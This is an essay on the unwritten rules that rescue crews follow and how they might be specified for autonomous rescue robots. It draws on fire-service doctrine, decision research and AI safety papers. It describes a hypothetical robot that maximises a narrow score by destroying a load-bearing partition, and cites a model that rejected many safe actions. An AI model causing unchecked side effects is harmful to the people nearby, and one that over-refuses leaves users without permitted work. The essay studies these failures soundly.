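# Unwritten rules in emergency rescue, and how far they can be specified for rescue robots

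## What rescue crews are told, and what they are expected to know

Firefighters and search-and-rescue crews work under orders and written procedures, but competent crews also follow many constraints that appear in neither, called tacit rules. They learn how much of a building to break to reach someone, how much injury to cause in freeing a trapped person, how much danger to accept themselves, and when to leave. These rules now also matter to engineers who want machines to do rescue work without a human driver. *Fuzzy-Logic-based model predictive control* (2025), a paper on coordinating search robots, describes a long-term objective of fully autonomous teams that need no human intervention on high-risk missions. Anyone who builds such a machine has to write down the rules crew members already know, or decide which choices the machine must pass to a person.

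Suppose an explosion has damaged a block of flats. Someone lies behind an internal partition, the door has jammed, and a robot with a cutting tool and a gripper has been told only to bring the person out. A firefighter given the same order would look at the wall, perhaps ask one question, and start work.

The order specifies only where the person should end up, not what the robot may cut or how it may pull. Plasterboard is cheap, but the timber behind it may hold up the floor above, and a gas pipe may run alongside. Cutting may also bring debris down on a neighbour or on the crew outside. Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, in *Search and Rescue Robotics*, a survey with data to 2006, point out that a robot can reasonably drag a wounded soldier to safety, because he probably has no spinal injury and lies in open space. A collapse victim is pinned in a small gap, and rescuers must first clear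 rubble and hold the spine still.

The order also does not cover other people the robot may find. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) simulates a small version of this problem, in which a user assigns a rescue vehicle one victim, but the vehicle has room for two and meets others on the way while every victim's deadline runs down. Finally, the order has no end condition, so it still applies if the person is already dead, the ceiling starts to move, or half an hour of cutting makes no progress.

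### Who decides, and under which documents

At a real emergency, the incident commander is responsible for most of these questions. This is the officer in charge of the scene, who decides what crews do and what risk they take. Under *Decision-making*, part of the national guidance published by the UK's National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), the commander assesses the hazards, weighs the benefit of each measure against its risk, sets priorities and keeps checking the plan against events. American services call the first and continuing assessment of the scene the size-up. Commanders must be able to justify what they did and what they decided not to do.

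No commander sees the whole scene, though. London Fire Brigade's *Command skills* (2022) accepts that one officer cannot make every decision, so the brigade divides large incidents into sectors, each with its own commander, and relies on every firefighter to assess risk personally and report changes. Whoever is holding the saw therefore often has to decide what to do about the timber behind the plasterboard. How much freedom that person should have is still disputed. The inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, asked NFCC to consider whether firefighters should sometimes be discouraged from departing from instructions on their own initiative. NFCC responded in April 2026 with new guidance, *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel*. A robot at the partition would take the place of the firefighter with the saw, well below the commander in rank.

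Crews also have standard operating procedures, a service's written instructions for a type of incident. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Guide to Developing Effective Standard Operating Procedures for Fire and EMS Departments* separates the department's rules for doing a job from the skill of doing it, and confines procedures to the rules. The procedure for driving a fire engine covers seat belts, permitted speeds and conduct at junctions, while training covers steering and braking. A robot programmed with a complete set of procedures would therefore still lack the skills that crews learn in training.

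Doctrine and law sit above the procedures. The UK National Operational Guidance Programme's *The Foundation for Incident Command* (since archived) explains that statute requires fire authorities to provide for firefighting and rescue and, as employers, to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable. These two duties are already in tension. National guidance ranks below statute, and the Fire Standards Board requires English services to have a strategy for embedding it. JESIP's *Joint Doctrine*, which covers joint work by the emergency services, ranks the documents from law at the top to each service's own policies at the bottom.

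Crews also act on habit, which that diagram leaves out. The U.S. Fire Administration's guide describes a hypothetical merger of two neighbouring fire departments. Even though everyone is well trained, experienced and familiar with the area, they may miscommunicate and clash at fires because each department had its own traditions and methods. The guide uses the example to argue for written procedures. The example also suggests that two competent crews can hold different tacit rules, in which case telling a robot to "do what a competent crew would do" does not specify a single behaviour.

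### Why a rule stays unwritten

The usual account of unwritten knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise one face among thousands without being able to say how. In Polanyi's analysis, we attend from the particulars (the set of the eyes, the line of the jaw) to the whole, and stop noticing the particulars. His other well-known example is the cyclist, who stays upright by steering into the fall along a curve that depends on speed and tilt. Physicists can write that rule down, but cyclists ride without knowing it, and reading it would not teach anyone to ride.

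NFCC's guidance describes a similar process in commanders, in which a cue at the scene can trigger a decision without any conscious comparison of options. An officer may conclude from the colour and speed of the smoke that a room is about to ignite, and afterwards name only some of the cues. But being unable to state what one knows does not mean that nobody can ever find it out. Polanyi noted that witnesses who could not describe a face could assemble one from a police collection of pictures of noses and mouths.

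His account explains only some of the unwritten rules. Many others are unwritten because nobody needed to write them. No procedure forbids a firefighter to pile rubble against the only exit, since no firefighter would do it. Rules like this are easy to state once someone has thought of them, but a robot's designer will find it hard to think of them all.

Other rules are left unwritten because departments don't want to be held to them. John Bentivoglio, a lawyer and volunteer rescue sergeant, wrote in Fire Engineering in the 1990s that American courts have generally protected fire departments from negligence suits, reasoning that the departments owe their duty to the public at large and not to any one person. A written procedure can remove that protection. In a Kansas case, a police procedure stated that officers "will" take an incapacitated drunk person into protective custody. Officers let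 one go, he was in a crash that killed someone, and the state's supreme court held that the procedure had created a duty to the victim. Bentivoglio advised departments to avoid "shall" and "will" in most cases, to avoid detail, and to open with a statement that commanders may modify everything that follows.

Fire departments get sued over their own procedures. In a 1997 opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Court of Appeals of Tennessee revived a suit by a firefighter's widow, who alleged that he died because his supervisor and others had broken department procedures. The U.S. Fire Administration's guide reports that courts give less weight to whether a document is called a "procedure" or a "guideline" than to its content, the training behind it and its enforcement. This is compatible with Bentivoglio's point about the verbs used in such documents.

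Some of the vagueness in rescue procedures is deliberate, so an engineer should not read it as proof that no firm rule exists. The robot's manufacturer has less room to be vague than the fire chief, because if the machine keeps a fixed distance from gas pipes, that distance is a number in its software that a court can read.

### A goal with nothing else in it

Engineers call the full statement of what a machine should and should not do its specification, whether it is a goal, a set of rules or an objective that the machine learns. The difficulty with the order at the partition is general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential statement of it, using the example of a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the designers reward only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes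 longer. The broken vase is a side effect, which is a change the machine causes on the way to its goal that its specification did not mention.

Suppose the designers score each plan at 1,000 points for getting the person out alive, minus one point per minute. Removing a single panel of plasterboard from the partition takes 14 minutes and scores 986. Driving straight through the partition, timbers included, takes 9 minutes and scores 991, so the robot drives through. The score doesn't include the floor above, so its collapse makes no difference unless it lands on the person. The designers can add a penalty for the floor, but they would also need penalties for damaging the gas pipe, the neighbour's ceiling, and the stairs the crew will need in ten minutes. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list everything a robot should avoid damaging, and conclude that what designers really want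 is closer to "perform the task subject to common-sense constraints".

One response is to penalise any change the robot makes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a paper that introduces a set of small test environments, describes the common version, which compares the world after the robot has acted with the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This is sensible for a robot in a tidy office, because the office is already roughly as people want it and most changes would make it worse.

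In a rescue that assumption is false. Doing nothing leaves the person behind the partition, where they may die, and the only way in is to break something. If the designers set the penalty high enough to protect every wall, the penalty for cutting the partition exceeds 1,000 points and the robot stays outside. If they set it low enough for the robot to cut through plasterboard, the robot may also cut through a joist of the same size, because a single penalty on "change" treats the two alike. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that a machine may knock over a vase to save a life but may not knock over an inhabited building, so it needs a value for each thing around it relative to its objective. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) likewise treats some side effects as unavoidable if the machine is to finish its task. A rescue robot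 therefore has to weigh damage against success, and neither "succeed at any cost" nor "do no harm" is an adequate rule for it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a capable enough machine would fill in the missing constraints by itself, as the firefighter does. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models robot tasks with a goal and a description of the scene, but no list of dangers. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. It can follow the order by using either the table or a closed drawer, but the drawer is safer. The best planner failed to find a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, yet produced a dangerous one on about 28%. Among 18 open models, the share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size, while the share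 of plans that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary reasoning models were better at avoiding danger, at 71% to 81%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. But in these tests, models that planned well did not always plan safely, so a robot's ability to carry out orders is not enough to show that it knows the constraints it wasn't told.

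Models can also fail by being too cautious. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on household hazards. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99% of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time, but it also rejected nearly a quarter of the safe ones. When it had to plan whole tasks, it completed 78% of them safely, the best result of the nine. Both studies used written descriptions of scenes, and neither tested the models on rescue work, so they give no error rate for it. A collapsed flat seen through dust is probably harder to judge than a written scene.

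### Three classes of rule

Most tacit rules fall into three classes, according to how hard they are to write down.

A *checkable rule* is one whose violation can be detected by measurement. Bentivoglio dislikes mandatory language but allows it for critical safety matters, such as requiring firefighters to work in pairs inside a burning building or on its roof. That rule can be checked by counting the firefighters. For the robot at the partition, a ban on cutting when the flammable gas reading is above a set limit would be a checkable rule.

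A *rule with exceptions* holds unless certain conditions apply, and the list of conditions may be incomplete. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the form with a care robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Each "unless" can attract another. Bentivoglio supplies a rescue case, in which a department orders crews to stabilise every crashed vehicle and immobilise the patient whenever injury is possible. An experienced lieutenant meets a car with minor damage, heavy traffic and a patient who is cold and reports no specific injury. He has the patient immobilised but leaves the car unstabilised. The hospital then finds a serious back injury, and the patient sues. The lieutenant had applied exceptions that seemed reasonable to him and that the written rule did not contain.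 (The medicine in the example is old, and NFCC revised UK guidance on freeing casualties from vehicles in January 2025.)

A *judgement* is a constraint that requires someone to weigh the case at hand, because no measurement or list of conditions can settle it. Under the firefighter safety maxim in the archived UK doctrine, for example, commanders and firefighters accept more risk the more a crew's action could achieve, and they do high-risk work only to save life or stop a rapid and significant escalation. The maxim doesn't give units for benefit or risk, or specify how much benefit justifies a given risk. Two good commanders could apply it to the same building and disagree, and an investigator would have to ask each for their reasons. NFCC's current guidance relies on "professional judgment" both when procedures don't cover the situation and when following them might do harm.

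Some classes are harder for machines than others. In *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing language-model planners, even strong models interpreted simple unconditional constraints more reliably than ones that depended on context. Stating the constraints in formal logic made plans safer, but sometimes caused the models to finish fewer tasks.

### Degrees of autonomy

How much of this knowledge a robot needs depends on how much a person still does. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to sense, plan, decide and act towards goals that a person or another system assigns, and grades it by independence from human interaction. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) distinguishes four modes for ground robots. In direct teleoperation, a person at a distance steers and sets the speed. In safeguarded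 teleoperation, the robot can block a dangerous command but does not plan another route. Under shared control, it contributes to the driving and may override the operator, sometimes wrongly. Under supervised autonomy, it carries out the task while a person watches. Full autonomy removes direct human control. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, by Delmerico, Mintchev and colleagues, found that the robots used in disaster work up to early 2018 were teleoperated or partly autonomous. An operator who makes each decision applies the tacit rules without anyone having to write them down. As the operator does less, more of those rules have to go into the specification, or the robot needs a handover, a point at which it stops and passes the decision to a person.

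## How crews learn the unwritten rules, and how researchers draw them out

As robots take over decisions from their operators, somebody has to find out which tacit rules the operators were applying. Experienced firefighters often can't say why they acted as they did, and many don't believe they made a choice at all, so simply asking them for their rules isn't enough. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, using interviews and, more recently, cameras.

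### Acting on recognition

The best-known study began as work for the US Army, which wanted to know how experts decide under extreme time pressure. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' service. All had at least 12 years, so the study has no novices for comparison. The officers described 32 incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when an officer could have acted differently.

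At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type required, usually within a minute. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points. This was a bigger departure than expected from textbook decision theory, in which people list their options and compare them. The researchers had guessed that officers in a hurry would compare only two options, and had thought that hypothesis radical.

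Klein and colleagues named this recognition-primed decision-making. One of their cases, a basement fire in an apartment building, shows the steps. The commander went down and saw the cue, flames filling a laundry chute and climbing past the ceiling. He matched it to a familiar type of fire, one that the building channels upwards. He now had a goal (contain it), an expectation about where the fire would go next, and a usual action, hitting the fire from above. An officer with a few seconds to spare will try the action out mentally to look for problems. This commander sent a hose to the second floor. He then found that the fire had already passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. This no longer fitted a fire he could contain, so he called for more crews and turned to searching for the occupants.

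Testing an action mentally matters more when the usual one doesn't fit. In another case, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over, which would endanger her and his crew, and fastening it from behind, which would strain her back. He rejected a second standard device for the same reasons, tried and failed to think of a simple way to adapt it, and settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

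The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope. Considering one option at a time is fast, but an officer can miss a better one that never comes to mind. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide and did not grade the decisions.

The researchers also looked for "if x, do y" rules that a complete novice could safely follow and found none, a negative result that bears directly on robots. "If the firefighters are in danger, remove them" is sound but useless to anyone who can't tell when they are in danger. Even "take the hose to the base of the fire" turned out to have conditions. When the interviewers asked one commander why he had sent his crew in through the front of a house instead of breaking the back windows, which might have been quicker, he explained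 that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house. Attacking from the back might be right if nobody was inside, if the house was not worth saving, or if an attack from inside would endanger the neighbouring buildings. In the terms used earlier, this is a rule with exceptions, and the exceptions came out only because the interviewers asked about an action he had never considered.

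### The critical decision method

The interview technique behind these findings is the critical decision method. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it in enough detail for others to use. Combined with the interview guide from the 1988 fire study, that description gives roughly the following procedure.

1. Choose the officer and the incident. Rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill, so it helps to ask colleagues whom they would trust. The incident should be recent, preferably from the last three months, and one that a less experienced officer would probably have handled badly. Routine work has become too automatic for the officer to describe, and in a wholly new situation the officer is a novice too.
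2. Let the officer tell the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Go through it again and build a timeline of events, cues and orders. Have the officer draw a map.
4. Mark the decision points. Include moments when the officer saw only one thing to do but a beginner might have done another.
5. Question the officer about each point. What did you see, hear or feel? What were you trying to achieve? What else did you consider, and why did you reject it? What would have happened if you had done nothing? Where would someone with less experience have gone wrong?
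6. Note each place where new information made the officer drop one goal for another.
7. Write up the incident, check it against the recording, and have a second person challenge the analysis.

Drawing out these rules is slow work. In the 1988 study, an interview took about two hours, and coding one incident took three to seven more. The interviewers asked officers to recreate what they had seen, heard and thought at the time, instead of simply asking why they had done something, since that question invites people to make up a reason.

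The method can uncover constraints that no procedure would list. During a gas leak, one commander had to decide whether to break into an empty house or look for the owners or a key. He decided against forcing his way in, since he worried that people already thought of fire crews as "ax-wielding morons". A robot that weighed only the cost of the door against the risk of an explosion would not have considered how the public sees firefighters.

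### What commanders in the UK and Nigeria described

Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016), in *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, used the same method with six commanders in the UK and ten in Nigeria, and identified 65 decision points. They classed 16 decisions (24.6%) as standard, meaning the officer followed the normal procedure, 41 (63.1%) as adaptive, meaning the officer adjusted the procedure to the case, and eight (12.3%) as creative.

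The adaptive decisions show what a written rule leaves out. Procedure requires a commander to request more resources when a fire needs them, but doesn't specify when to ask or for how many. A junior British officer was about to ask for 12 more fire engines when an assistant chief, judging the fire's size and its potential to spread, told him to ask for 15. In Nigeria, a commander faced a fire big enough to call for the largest hose, but he ordered a smaller one because he had seen cracks in the walls and thought that so much water might bring the building down. He made an exception to the usual rule of matching the hose to the fire to avoid a side effect of the kind described earlier.

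A British crew commander did not pull his crews back 200 metres from gas cylinders, although the manual required it. The researchers counted this as a creative decision and a sign of expertise, but an investigator might describe it differently. An officer who had done the same thing and lost a firefighter would be unlikely to appear in the study, because the researchers recruited participants partly on rank and on the good opinion of colleagues. They also asked for unusual incidents, so the results don't show that commanders depart from procedure in three quarters of their everyday decisions.

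The same line of research has produced lists of cues. In *Eliciting experts' knowledge in emergency response organizations*, Okoli, Weller and Watt (2014) interviewed 17 experienced firefighters and sorted the cues the firefighters looked for into five classes by the kind of information each gave. A larger study, *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, drew on 30 firefighters in the two countries and identified 41 cues. It divides them into safety cues, cues to the nature of the problem, environmental cues, emotive cues, and cues about command and control of the incident.

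Engineers can use an inventory like this to learn what a robot may need to sense, and ordinary instruments can measure some of the items. Klein and colleagues' checklist includes the colour and amount of smoke, the building's materials and wind speed. But a designer who knows that officers look at smoke colour still doesn't know which shade should keep a robot from entering, or how much weight to give the colour against a report that someone is inside.

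### What cameras recorded

All of these findings depend on memory. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, instead used head-mounted cameras to film 23 incident commanders from six UK fire services at 33 real incidents, including house fires, road crashes and storm damage. Within 24 hours, each commander watched the film and explained what they had been thinking.

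Two of the researchers, both serving fire officers, coded the footage into three activities. Looking around or taking in information counted as assessing the situation. Setting priorities or working out what to do counted as planning, as when a commander said that if the crew couldn't contain the smoke, they would need more firefighters in breathing apparatus. Giving orders and controlling the work counted as action. The two agreed on more than 95% of the sequence in three excerpts that both coded.

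British guidance at the time assumed that commanders assess, then plan, then act. In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight from the first assessment to action. The pattern continued through the incident. In the first incident for each of the 23 commanders, assessment led directly to action 78% of the time on average. An average incident contained about 41 spells of assessment, 17 of action and between five and six of planning. Commanders seldom showed signs of anticipating how the situation would develop. The pattern held whether or not the incident was dangerous or urgent.

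This fits the recognition model well and doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a fire months earlier. But a camera records a plan only if the commander says it aloud or makes it visible, so someone who thought for two seconds and then gave an order would appear to have skipped the planning. The interviews could catch some of these cases, but the researchers used them mainly to confirm their coding. The study therefore shows that commanders rarely plan explicitly, though they may plan silently more often. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also did not assess whether the decisions were good.

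### How services pass the rules on

Firefighters learn most of the unwritten rules on the job. In the departments that Klein and colleagues studied, every officer had started as a firefighter and taken on command gradually. Klein and MacGregor observe that experts compare notes between calls and pose real and hypothetical problems to one another. UK services long relied on this kind of learning for command as well. According to *command decisions*, an article on British training, the national definitions of fire service jobs did not list decision-making as a separate competence, and the Fire Service College did not teach it as a separate part of its courses. Officers practised it by taking charge of exercises.

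Nobody has shown that this apprenticeship reliably teaches the right rules. The camera study offers a little evidence that it changes behaviour. Commanders with more years in their current role were more likely to act once they had a plan, rather than go back to gathering information. The correlation was modest overall (0.38) and very strong (0.90) at urgent, dangerous incidents, but there were only 11 of those. Experience made no measurable difference to how often commanders skipped explicit planning. UK crews also have fewer opportunities to learn this way, because they attend fewer serious incidents than their predecessors did.

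Services fill part of the gap with simulated incidents and formal assessments. *Systematic Incident Command Training and Organisational Competence* analyses 1,261 assessments from 2017 to 2019, all made with a scoring system that fire services use in the UK and abroad. About one candidate in ten failed. First-level commanders who failed tended to be weak at interpreting information, for example at picking out key cues in time or understanding what a hazard implied. Second-level commanders failed slightly more often (11.1% against 9.5%), though the difference is too small to prove much. The paper plausibly suggests that this is because second-level officers are promoted quickly and respond alone, whereas first-level officers work within a team that can check their thinking. The study doesn't compare officers before and after training, so it can't show that the training works. Each service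 also sets its own definition of "what good looks like" within the scoring system, so an officer could pass in one service with behaviour that would fail in another.

In *Goal-oriented training affects decision-making processes* (2015), Cohen-Hatton and Honey report that training focused on goals affected decisions in virtual environments and simulated incidents. Their results leave open whether the effect lasts through years of real incidents.

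National guidance from NFCC also has commanders link each decision to a goal, as part of its "decision control process". The process has four stages: situation, plan, decision controls and action. The decision controls are a quick mental check that applies even when a cue has prompted a commander to skip the planning stage. Commanders ask themselves why they want to take the action, what they expect to happen, and whether the benefit justifies the risk. They should make this check before acting if they can, or as soon as possible afterwards. They should also record important decisions and the reasons for them. These records could be useful to a robot's designers because they date from the incident rather than from an interview months later.

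Drills are the other main way of teaching. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Updated Firefighting Search & Rescue Training* (2026) describes an American example, a free online course on searching single-storey houses. The institute burns full-size buildings and turns the results into "tactical considerations", of which the April 2026 revision has 12. In one of the three new ones, it advises crews to ventilate rooms far from the fire as soon as possible, closing them off first if nobody has yet put water on the fire. Instructors also get scenario sheets for drills, questions to discuss afterwards, and forms for timing how quickly a crew forces a door or drags a casualty out. These forms can show whether a crew has become faster, but the institute reports no measurements of whether crews who take the course search differently at real fires. Its advice is also less definite than an engineer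 might hope, since it words each new consideration as a tactic to "consider" and leaves the decision to the crew.

### Where experts' accounts go wrong

An expert may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little awareness of what influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues replied that the officers they interviewed were recalling real events in familiar work, and that the officers firmly denied having compared options even when the questions pushed them to say they had. They still described their interviews as a source of hypotheses and not as firm evidence for their model.

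Their most famous case shows why the caution is sensible. A captain and his crew were hosing flames in a house, but the water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense". The researchers inferred that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the failure of the water. They may well be right, but he was describing the fire ten years later, when he knew where it had been. That knowledge could have made the heat and the quiet stand out in his memory. We also don't know how often he had stood in hot, quiet rooms over sound floors. A designer who turned this case into a rule for withdrawing a robot would be relying on one success, without knowing how often the rule would raise false alarms.

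Researchers can shorten the delay between a decision and the firefighter's account of it. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes recorded firefighters' spoken reasoning while they commanded simulated fires. The firefighters didn't have to recall their reasoning later, but the fires weren't real.

Experts also disagree. The commander who attacked the house fire from the front complained that officers who should have known better too often went round the back. Another commander gave up a burning high-rise to save the rest of the block, though a subordinate strongly objected and wanted to keep fighting the fire. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may avoid contradicting each other openly for professional reasons. A panel of officers may therefore agree on a rule that several of them would not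 follow.

Experts also can't rely on recognition when an incident is unlike any they have met. Klein and colleagues describe a fire at an oil pumping station that brought in fire companies from six small towns. The chiefs had never seen anything like it, argued for two days, and took a third day off to plan. The fire lasted a week, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires before. Root (2022), in *Decisions in the Dark*, gives the example of the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, where thirteen men died. The crew could have sheltered on ground that had already burned, but doing so was outside their experience, and they trusted their intuition instead. Rules taken from experts' past incidents will also fail to cover incidents unlike those the experts have met.

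### Learning a robot's constraints from interviews and video

For a robot's designer, the most useful question in the interview guide is probably the one about what a less experienced officer would have got wrong, because a robot has less experience than any recruit and will consider actions that no firefighter would think to forbid. Designers can make the question concrete by bringing the robot's plans to the interview. In the earlier example, the robot's best-scoring plan was to drive straight through the partition, timbers included. An officer who saw that plan would object at once, and the designers could write down the objection as a constraint. It would help to show the plan to firefighters as well as commanders, because the robot is replacing the firefighter who uses the saw. Okoli and colleagues excluded ordinary firefighters, and the other two main studies also concentrated on officers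 in command.

Interviewers should also ask what the officer expected to see next, and how soon. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were reaching the base of the fire. It didn't, and he concluded that the fire was somewhere deeper inside. A designer can turn an answer like this into something close to a checkable rule. If the expected change has not appeared within a minute, the robot stops and hands over control, without needing to understand why its plan is failing.

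For other cues, engineers will need measurements that interviews can't supply. At the same fire, crew members reported that the roof felt spongy, and the commander went up, agreed and ordered everyone off. The researchers thought people could learn this feeling only by walking on both spongy roofs and firm ones. A robot might be able to measure how far a roof gives under its weight, but engineers would first need readings from roofs that held and roofs that failed.

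A machine could learn from helmet video without anyone having to put a rule into words, but a camera doesn't record heat on the skin or the give of a floor, and the captain in the hot, quiet room relied partly on feeling the heat. Video also contains few of the mistakes that a robot most needs to avoid. If crews never cut through a load-bearing timber, the footage doesn't show whether they were avoiding it or it was out of their way. A system that imitates the footage will copy bad decisions along with good ones unless someone grades them first. Footage is also scarce. The British researchers filmed 33 incidents and erased the recordings within 30 days because they had promised to protect the people in them.

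Disagreements between experts need to stay in the record. If half the officers would attack a fire from the front and half from the back, averaging their answers would not produce a usable tactic. The designers can ask each officer separately what would change their mind, which may reveal a condition that explains the split, such as whether anyone is inside. If it doesn't, the fire service using the robot has to choose one answer and take responsibility for it, or have the robot hand the decision to a person.

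## Deciding whether to send anyone in

Experienced officers disagree openly about when to send a crew into a burning building. American fire services have had written rules on the subject for forty years, so this decision is a good test of how much written rules can settle.

### The written rules

The Phoenix Fire Department in Arizona has had a short set of risk rules since 1986. Coleman published them in *Rules of Engagement*, alongside comments from fire chiefs around the country. Firefighters first assess the survival profile, which is a judgement, from visible conditions, of whether anyone in the burning part of the building could still be alive. They may then risk their lives "a lot" for savable lives, "a little" for savable property, and not at all for lives or buildings already lost.

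The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) has similar principles in its standard on firefighter safety, NFPA 1500. Compliance is mostly voluntary, but courts often look to such standards when they decide what care a department owed. NVFC's *Understanding & Implementing Standards NFPA 1500, 1720, and 1851*, a guide for volunteer departments, reprints the 2007 text. Under that text, departments should put firefighters at significant risk only where they might save endangered lives. They should reduce the risks of protecting property, and accept no risk where they can save neither lives nor property. If the risk is excessive, crews should keep to defensive operations, which usually means fighting the fire from outside.

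NFPA has since merged this standard with two others, on safety officers and incident management, into NFPA 1550, the *Standard for Emergency Responder Health and Safety* (2024). The risk principles do not seem to have been disputed during the merger. The public comments in the committee papers, NFPA's *Standard for Emergency Responder Health and Safety Second Draft Meeting* (2023), concern contaminated areas in fire stations, breathing apparatus after a fire, and behavioural health. A specification should still use the wording of the 2024 edition, because small changes in wording matter. In Coleman's column, an Illinois battalion chief summarised NFPA 1500 as allowing firefighters to risk their lives for a life "known to be in the structure", but the standard requires only a potential to save someone. Firefighters outside a dark, silent house at three in the morning, who do not know whether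 anyone is inside, could justify a dangerous search under the standard but not under the chief's summary.

The longest list is the International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival*, which has eleven rules for crews and fourteen for incident commanders. Some can be checked, such as the rule that the commander must keep a separate team ready to rescue firefighters. But the rules about whether to enter use the same three steps as Phoenix's, with different adjectives. Crews should take "limited" risk to protect savable property and "vigilant and measured" risk to rescue savable lives.

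IAFC explains limited risk as reasonable, cautious and conservative, and measured risk as calculated and controlled. These terms don't specify a level of heat, smoke or danger. In a commentary that IAFC published under the same title, the retired chief who led the project quotes a dictionary definition of "limited" and concludes that there is a line firefighters may not cross, but he doesn't say where it is. He calls "savable" the key word but doesn't define it. He does give one figure that an engineer could use, from laboratory tests in which some unprotected lightweight floors collapsed six and a half minutes after flames reached them.

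A commander who has judged that someone can be saved has made most of the decision before applying the rule. The British maxim that accepted risk should rise with potential benefit also requires the commander to judge that benefit first.

John Salka, then a battalion chief in New York, argued in Coleman's column that fires move too fast for fixed rules. He feared that a crew would reach a house with people trapped inside and be unable to start because it had not met some requirement. A deputy chief in Dallas agreed that hard rules would hamper commanders. Frank Schaper, a Missouri chief, disagreed and proposed ten rules, including never entering without a charged hose, even for a rescue, and staying out of any burning building with a truss roof. A robot could follow Schaper's rules if it could recognise a truss roof, but they would also keep it out in the case Salka feared, when people are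 trapped inside and a requirement has not been met.

### The dispute over survival profiles

The Phoenix procedure gives a better idea of what "savable" means through examples, which Marsar quotes in *Survivability Profiling* (2010). When a fire is in a rear bedroom and smoke has spread through the house, someone may survive if a search starts quickly, so crews may take calculated risks. When dense, pressurized smoke reaches down to the floor, anyone inside is probably dead, and any rescue attempt should be very cautious. A building that is mostly on fire would probably have a "zero survivability profile".

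Fire Engineering's article *Survivability Profiling* quotes the bedroom example with one extra word, so that crews may extend "limited" risk. Under the department's own rules, crews take small risks for property and large ones for lives. The extra word could therefore mean that crews take no more risk for a person in a smoky house than for property.

Stephen Marsar, a New York fire captain, argues that crews go in because someone could be alive, when they should ask whether anyone probably is. If not, they should put the fire out first and search when it is relatively safe. In an earlier article, from 2009, Marsar cites a Boston Globe review of 52 fires that killed 80 firefighters between 1997 and 2004. Only 14 of the fires involved any suspicion that occupants were trapped, and only six had people inside when crews arrived.

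Marsar's main example is a house fire in Keokuk, Iowa, in December 1999. A mother covered in soot told the first crew that her children were inside. Three firefighters went in, although there were too few people to fight the fire at the same time. They brought out twins, who never revived. The three firefighters then died in a flashover, when everything in a space ignites almost at once, and a third child also died. Their chief said afterwards that the children had probably been dead already. The fire fits Marsar's argument, but it conflicts with his statement that no civilian died at any of the 52 fires, because it happened within the years the review covers. Either the review left Keokuk out or the statement is wrong.

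In the Globe figures, nobody was inside at 46 of the 52 fires. A crew can't tell whether anyone is inside by judging whether a person could survive the smoke. A strict survival profile might have kept some crews out of those buildings, but only by coincidence.

Marsar's 2010 article adds a time limit of about ten minutes. Its main support is a 1967 hospital study of 27 burned patients, of whom 24 died, all after exposures of less than ten minutes. Marsar reasons that if a crew takes four to six minutes to arrive, it may have only two to four more to find people and get them out. But the doctors had selected patients with flame burns to the face, singed nasal membranes and burns from an enclosed fire. Because flames had reached these patients, the study is weak evidence about someone two rooms away behind a closed door.

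Brennan (2010) accepts that crews should judge conditions before they enter, but rejects what Marsar infers from the deaths. Five civilians died at the structure fires that killed 102 firefighters from 2007 to 2009. Brennan argues that if firefighters were dying for people beyond saving, many more civilians would have been found dead at those fires. He concludes that departments are failing to make the scene safe for their crews. His argument is a good reply to the claim that crews die for doomed victims, but it is weaker against the evidence that they die in empty buildings.

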